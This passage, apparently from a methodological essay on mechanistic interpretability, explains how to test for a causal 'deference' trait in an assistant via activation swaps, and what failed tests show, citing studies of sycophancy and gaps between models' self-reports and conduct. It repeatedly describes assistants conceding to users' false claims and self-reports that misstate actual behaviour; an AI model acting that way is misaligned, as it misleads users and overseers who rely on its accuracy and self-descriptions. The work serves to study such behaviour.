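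In a trait test, the researcher can compare each swapped state with one that the network produces without a swap. If the swap copies a high level of deference into a firm assistant, the researcher can run the firm assistant's question after the source's opening and record the state at the same site. The swapped state should be closer to this recorded state than the original state was, at least in the directions that affect later layers. The swapped and recorded states need not match exactly, because the two openings also differ in wording.

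A swap can have perfect IIA and still change more than deference, because IIA here is computed only from "concede" and "keep". For example, the swap might make the assistant agree about Sydney but also switch languages or forget the user's name, while the assistant with the deferential opening does neither. The researcher can check for such side effects by comparing the full next-token probabilities and by asking for a few unrelated answers after each swap, such as a sum or a translation.

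### Several causal models with the same score

Even with a natural state and a modest effect, a result may fit more than one causal model. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. The three-neuron network is a small example. Wu and colleagues note that a computation such as x − x + x copies its input in two different ways, and they interpret the network as doing the same. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction between the two ways is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would give the misleading direction the role of the third neuron. They argue that it is less artificial in a real transformer, because such a rotation would have to mix attention heads with MLPs, which seem to have different functions.

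Some alternative explanations only rename the variable, for example as firmness instead of deference. Others differ about what the network computes but predict the same outputs for every prompt in the test. Suppose the network has one disposition to give in about facts and another to go along with plans, and every opening in the test either raises both or lowers both. A subspace that contains both dispositions would pass every swap, including swaps on a behaviour that wasn't used to learn the subspace.

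To separate these models, the researcher needs openings in which the two dispositions differ. One opening could describe an assistant that accepts whatever the user says about facts but criticises every weak plan. The researcher then copies the subspace from this assistant into two firm ones, one facing a wrong claim and the other a poor plan. If the subspace holds a single level of deference, either both or neither should become more willing to give way. If only the assistant facing the wrong claim gives way, the subspace carries at least two quantities, even if the single-variable model scored well before.

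## What would a failed test show about the trait?

The deference test depends on more than the hypothesis that the network has a trait variable. The researcher also assumes that the prompts change how deferential the assistant is, that the variable reaches the chosen site, that it lies in a linear subspace there, and that DAS can find this subspace. If the swaps fail, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it need not be the one about the trait. The pattern of failures helps to narrow it down:

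| Result | What it mainly counts against | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers don't fit the high-level model | The rule or the prompts | Revise them and test on new questions |
| Whole-state patching has no effect | The site | Patch more positions and other layers |
| The whole state works, but no small subspace does | A compact linear form at this site | Raise the number of dimensions step by step |
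| The subspace splits into the words of the instruction | A trait variable at this site | Search later layers, use openings in other words |
| Swaps work in one direction only | Often just the yes-or-no scoring | Compare log odds, patch several positions together |
| The subspace works for one family of behaviours only | A common cause | Learn a subspace in the other family and test it on the first |
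| Questionnaire answers move, but conduct does not | The questionnaire as a measure of conduct | Learn the subspace from conduct instead |
| Swapping one trait moves others | The separateness of the traits | Use openings that vary the traits independently |

### Failures before the search for a subspace

Sometimes the ordinary answers already contradict the high-level model. For example, an assistant with the firm opening might reject correct objections as well as wrong ones, which would fit a different rule, "concede only if D is high", that doesn't depend on the status of the claim. This rule still contains a deference variable, so the mismatch only counts against the way the high-level model combines D and C. The researcher can adopt the new rule but has to test it on new questions, because the old ones suggested it. If both openings lead to the same behavior, the network may still have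 a deference variable that is set by something else, such as fine-tuning or conversation history.

A null result from whole-state patching is evidence about the site that was patched. Suppose two prompts have the same length, differ only in the opening and lead to different answers. Copying all of the source prompt's states at one layer into the other prompt's run must reproduce the source's next-token probabilities, because the later layers compute only from those states. Some set of positions in that layer therefore carries the difference, even if the chosen position does not.

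Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives an example of how much the position matters. Models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and Laubrock exchanged internal states between versions of the same model from different stages of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the two models with a saved version from each stage, exchanging states from the middle layers onwards transferred the change in the answers when the states came from positions after the text, but not when they came from the text itself. A researcher who patched only the text in those layers would have missed the change.

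### The whole state works, but no small subspace does

If copying the whole state at a site makes a firm assistant deferential, that state carries something that affects deference. DAS may still find no small subspace with the same effect. The search may have used too few dimensions or training pairs, or it may have settled on a poor solution. The researcher can check for a poor solution by repeating the search from several random starts.

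The variable may also have a form that no rotation can isolate. Suppose the network uses two numbers as the coordinates of a point, storing the level of deference as the point's distance from zero and the topic of the conversation as its angle from a fixed axis. If the base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (0, 2), the swap should change the distance from 1 to 2 and leave the angle unchanged. Copying only the first number gives (0, 0), at distance 0, and copying only the second gives (1, 2), at distance of about 2.2. Copying both gives the right distance but also transfers the topic. The network would then have a deference variable that a linear search misses.

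The neuron-by-neuron alignment of the AND network also failed only because of an arbitrary choice of axes, and Geiger and colleagues call the negative conclusion drawn from that failure "spurious".

Plotting the score against the number of dimensions swapped can help explain the failure. A jump at six dimensions would suggest that the variable occupies more dimensions than expected. A gradual rise until the whole state is swapped would be consistent with a network that stores the opening's words, since the words differ in many ways at once. The researcher can then try a simple nonlinear map and run the same search in an untrained copy of the network as a control.

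A subspace that passes the interchange test may encode words rather than the trait, as BERT's supposed entailment variable did. For deference, a smaller part of the subspace might transfer only the word "agree" from the instruction. The network may then be producing the behaviour directly from the words, or it may compute the level of deference later than the site tested. The researcher should therefore repeat the search in later layers and at positions after the opening. A subspace with too many dimensions may also contain both the words and the level. To check, the researcher can remove the part that carries the words and swap the rest. If the swap still works, including with openings that call for deference in unfamiliar terms, the trait hypothesis remains plausible.

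### Readable but without effect

A probe may recover the level of deference from a site where swaps along the probe's direction do almost nothing. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate three reasons why a direction can have so little effect. Let p be the network's next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses a concept and a 0 for every other token. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change v in the activations into changes in the logits, the scores from which the network computes p. To first order, the change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is

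Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation all weight tokens by p. The first factor is capacity, which measures how strongly the change affects the output at all. The second is responsiveness. If q is the total probability of the concept's tokens, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.1 when q is 1% or 99%. The third factor, alignment, is high if the change raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the others, and negative if it lowers them.

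Shafran and Geva tested the factors by adding directions for 50 concepts to the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the intervention suppress the concept. This follows from the formula for tiny changes, but it also held in these experiments, where the interventions were of ordinary size. However, the experiments used steering and word lists rather than swaps of a character trait.

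The same formula applies to a swap if v is the part of the difference between source and base that the swap copies. The next step depends on which factor is low. Capacity can be low because later layers don't use the direction, or because the two inputs hardly differ along it, and the researcher can measure that difference directly. If responsiveness is low, the researcher needs questions on which the assistant is closer to conceding. If alignment is low, the direction may be changing something else, such as how often the assistant apologises.

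Alignment also depends on the context. For each passage, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most increase a concept's probability there. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction from one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. A subspace learned from factual disputes might therefore have little effect in other contexts, even if the network represents deference in both. But the direction that best promotes certain words may not be the direction in which the network stores a concept, so this finding doesn't show that stored variables change direction between contexts.

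Hsu and colleagues found a related gap in their study of students' questionnaires. They estimated the correlations between scales from the model's answers and, separately, from probes on its activations, then compared both sets with the human correlations. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the slope of this comparison was 0.53 for the answers and 1.44 for the probes. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model, the slopes were 1.53 and 1.77. The smaller model's activations seem to contain structure that barely shows in its answers. However, a control with synthetic data showed that the probes themselves inflate the slopes somewhat.

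### Swaps that work in one direction only

Suppose copying a deferential state into a firm assistant makes it concede, but copying a firm state into a deferential assistant doesn't stop it from conceding. The difference may come entirely from where the two assistants start. For example, if the log odds of conceding are −1 for the firm assistant and 5 for the deferential one, and the swap transfers half of the difference, each shifts by 3 and ends at 2. The firm assistant's probability of conceding rises from 27% to 88%, so it now usually concedes. The deferential assistant's probability falls from 99% to 88%, so it still usually concedes.

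Such extreme starting points are common. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice about dilemmas and sampled 20 replies from each. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly between two courses of action, a model's replies agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average.

Redundancy can produce the same pattern. If the assistant concedes whenever either of two token positions carries a high level of deference, copying a high level into one of them is enough to make a firm assistant concede. Copying a low level into one position has no effect on a deferential assistant, because the other position still carries the high level. Patching both positions at once would restore the symmetry. If the asymmetry remains when both positions are patched and the effect is measured in log odds, the high-level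 model should treat firmness and deference as separate variables rather than as two ends of one scale.

### One family of behaviours and not the others

The failures so far are mostly not evidence against a common cause, but it would be evidence against one if a subspace learned from factual disputes worked on new disputes and had no effect on how the assistant treats a poor plan. If the network used a single level of deference everywhere, the intervention should have changed both.

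The researcher first has to check that an intervention at this site could have worked on the plans. The openings must change how the assistant responds to plans in ordinary runs, and patching the whole state at the same site must transfer that change. Next, the researcher learns a second subspace from the plans and applies it to the factual disputes. If each subspace works well in its own family and fails in the other, separate dispositions are the better explanation. If the subspace from the plans works in both families, the one from the factual disputes was probably too specific, and a common cause is still possible.

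A single subspace learned from both families together could contain two separate quantities, so it wouldn't show that the two dispositions are one variable. To test that, the researcher would still need the openings that set the dispositions differently.

A reversed effect also differs from no effect. Laubrock fine-tuned a model on instruction data that included 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about the authorship of news texts. This improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where they followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts. The model apparently used the same internal quantity throughout, although in chats that quantity indicated the opposite authorship. If a deference swap reliably made the assistant more critical of plans, the two families might likewise share a variable that later layers use in opposite ways.

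### Questionnaire answers move and conduct does not

If a swap makes the assistant endorse the item about going along with what others want but leaves it just as firm about Sydney, that is also a failure to transfer between families. Behavioural studies suggest this would be common.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave an agreeable persona to 12 instruction-tuned models. They measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its choice when a user disagreed about a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer. They then tried to predict from the results whether a run had used the persona. Questionnaire scores for agreeableness predicted this strongly, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 across three ways of writing the persona, while the coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. Conduct differed little between the two conditions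 in these models, so a swap between them would have had little difference to transfer. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found clear effects of such personas on some models, so the result depends on the model and the task.

One possible explanation is that questionnaires written for humans cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about habits of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five factors with reliabilities of at least 0.93. But scores on these factors had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.10 for deference, a factor that covers staying within the request and withholding judgment more than giving in to users.

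The result for deference is weak evidence by itself, because the human ratings were so unreliable (0.31) that even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.55. Guardedness, or how cautious a model is, had the most reliable ratings, but its correlation was −0.14. The study also compares different models, whereas a swap tests whether answers and conduct change together within one model.

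Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, examined changes within models. They distinguish two reasons why a model's self-report might match its conduct. The self-report and the conduct may both depend on the same stable state of the model, which they call common-cause coupling. Alternatively, the questionnaire may still be in the conversation when the behavioural task begins, so that the model follows what it has just written. They tested 11 models with questions about specific intentions, varying the sampling settings, the system prompt and the policy the questions described.

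Stated intentions correlated with sycophancy at 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. For honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence held up on review, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Sycophantic behavior didn't carry over between the two set-ups (a correlation of −0.02), although the self-reports did (0.59). Having models play different characters made the self-reports even more consistent, but their correlation with sycophancy in separate conversations reached only 0.09.

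In the deference test, the researcher needs to run the questionnaire and the factual dispute separately. Otherwise, a swap that changed only the questionnaire answer could affect the dispute through the text of that answer, and the researcher would mistake this effect for evidence of a shared variable.

If separate runs confirm the failure, the subspace may hold the assistant's description of itself or a tendency to agree with any item. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often agreed with contradictory items. Items with the opposite meaning, such as "I hold my ground when others disagree", can separate these possibilities, since a deference swap should lower agreement with them. The researcher should then learn a subspace from conduct and apply it to the questionnaire. If that works, although the questionnaire subspace did not change conduct, the questionnaire answers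 probably depend on both deference and something else that was easier to find in the first search.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap between questionnaire answers and advice. They turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended the impulsive action. However, advice differs from conduct, since someone who is cautious in their own affairs may still encourage a friend to take a risk. A trait test should include advice as a separate family of behaviour, not as a substitute for conduct.

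### Swapping one trait moves others

A deference swap might also make the assistant warmer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, for this kind of spill-over, using facts about entities such as cities and people instead of traits. To test a subspace for a city's continent, they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and copy in the subspace's value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to Asia. They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French.

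For an attribute A, the benchmark uses three scores:

- Cause is the share of swaps on questions about A after which the model gives the source's value.
- Iso is the share of swaps on questions about another attribute after which the model keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle is ½ (Cause + Iso).

In Llama2-7B, copying the whole state had an average Disentangle score of 40.5% on entities that were not in the training data, and DAS scored 56.5%. Multi-task DAS, which also trains the subspace so that swapping it doesn't change the other attributes, scored 60.1%, and 65.6% on new prompt wordings. A swap that does nothing would score about 50%, the average of a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of 100%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The Cause and Iso scores therefore need to be reported separately.

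The results for individual attributes also matter, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose a deference swap produces the predicted conduct in 90% of disputes, and leaves formality unchanged in 96% of cases and warmth in 60%. Iso, the average of the formality and warmth results, is 78%. Disentangle, the average of Iso and the 90% conduct result, is 84%, which sounds good even though the swap changed the assistant's warmth in 40% of cases.

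None of the five supervised methods Huang and colleagues tried could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate language from continent. They searched only the last token of each entity's name, so the difficult pairs may be represented separately elsewhere in the network. Iso also counts some correct changes as errors. If an intervention changes a city's country from France to Japan, its continent should change too, but Iso penalizes this. In a trait test, the high-level model should specify which other traits ought to change along with the one being tested.

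If swapping deference also changes warmth, the openings may have varied both traits together, since descriptions of deferential people often make them sound pleasant. The researcher should add openings for a cold but deferential assistant and a warm but firm one, then train the subspace so that swapping it leaves warmth unchanged. If the assistant behaves as these openings describe, the network must distinguish the combinations somewhere, so a failure to separate the traits suggests a problem with the site or the search. If deference swaps still change warmth but warmth swaps never change deference, deference may influence warmth, and the high-level model needs an arrow from deference to warmth. If no opening can produce one trait without the other, the network may have a single broader trait, such as agreeableness.

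Han and colleagues report apparent spill-over from prompts alone. A persona with high self-regulation was associated with higher conscientiousness, and they conclude that it also reduced agreeableness and openness. Their evidence for the reductions is that both traits had negative coefficients in a regression on all six trait scores. Each coefficient compares runs with equal scores on the other five traits, so it doesn't establish that the trait fell.

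### Why a failed search cannot prove absence

To show that a network has no deference variable, a researcher would have to rule out every set of positions, every layer and every way of encoding the variable. No search covers all of these. Allowing every possible map wouldn't help, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm. A claim of absence therefore needs to state its limits, as in "no subspace of up to 32 dimensions in the residual stream, at these positions, transfers deference between facts and plans".

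A failed search is evidence that the variable is absent only if the search would have found it had it been there. The researcher can check this by fine-tuning a copy of the network until it has a known variable that affects all the behaviours, then running the same search on the copy with the same number of training pairs. If the search finds this planted variable even when its effect is as small as the differences in deference, the original failure is evidence about deference.

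The conclusion from a failed test applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Laubrock tested whether models could judge the truth of negated statements. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use it in their answers until after post-training. Similarly, a deference variable that has no influence in one version of an assistant could gain influence in the next.

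### What remains of a psychological test

The causal theory of validity requires that deference cause the answers to a questionnaire. If a test fails at only one site, or with only one kind of map, deference might still cause them. If a well-controlled test shows that the effect doesn't carry over between families, that is evidence against deference as the cause, because the answers and the conduct then seem to have separate causes inside the network. The questionnaire might still validly measure something narrower, such as how the assistant describes itself.

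A trait that fails the test may also remain useful for prediction. In the Sydney example, each of the three tests matches the opening line nine times out of ten. If the questionnaire answer is deferential, the chance that the assistant also agrees about Sydney is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, compared with 50% without that answer. This holds whether the network has one deference variable or three separate dispositions.

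But the regularity has to hold in the conditions where people will use it. Kocielnik and colleagues' correlation of 0.53 for honesty might help predict a model's conduct in later conversations, but their correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy would not, because it disappeared once the questionnaire was no longer in the model's context. If further training changed only one of several separate dispositions, so that the assistant corrected every factual error regardless of the opening line, its questionnaire answers would no longer predict how it responds to the error about Sydney.
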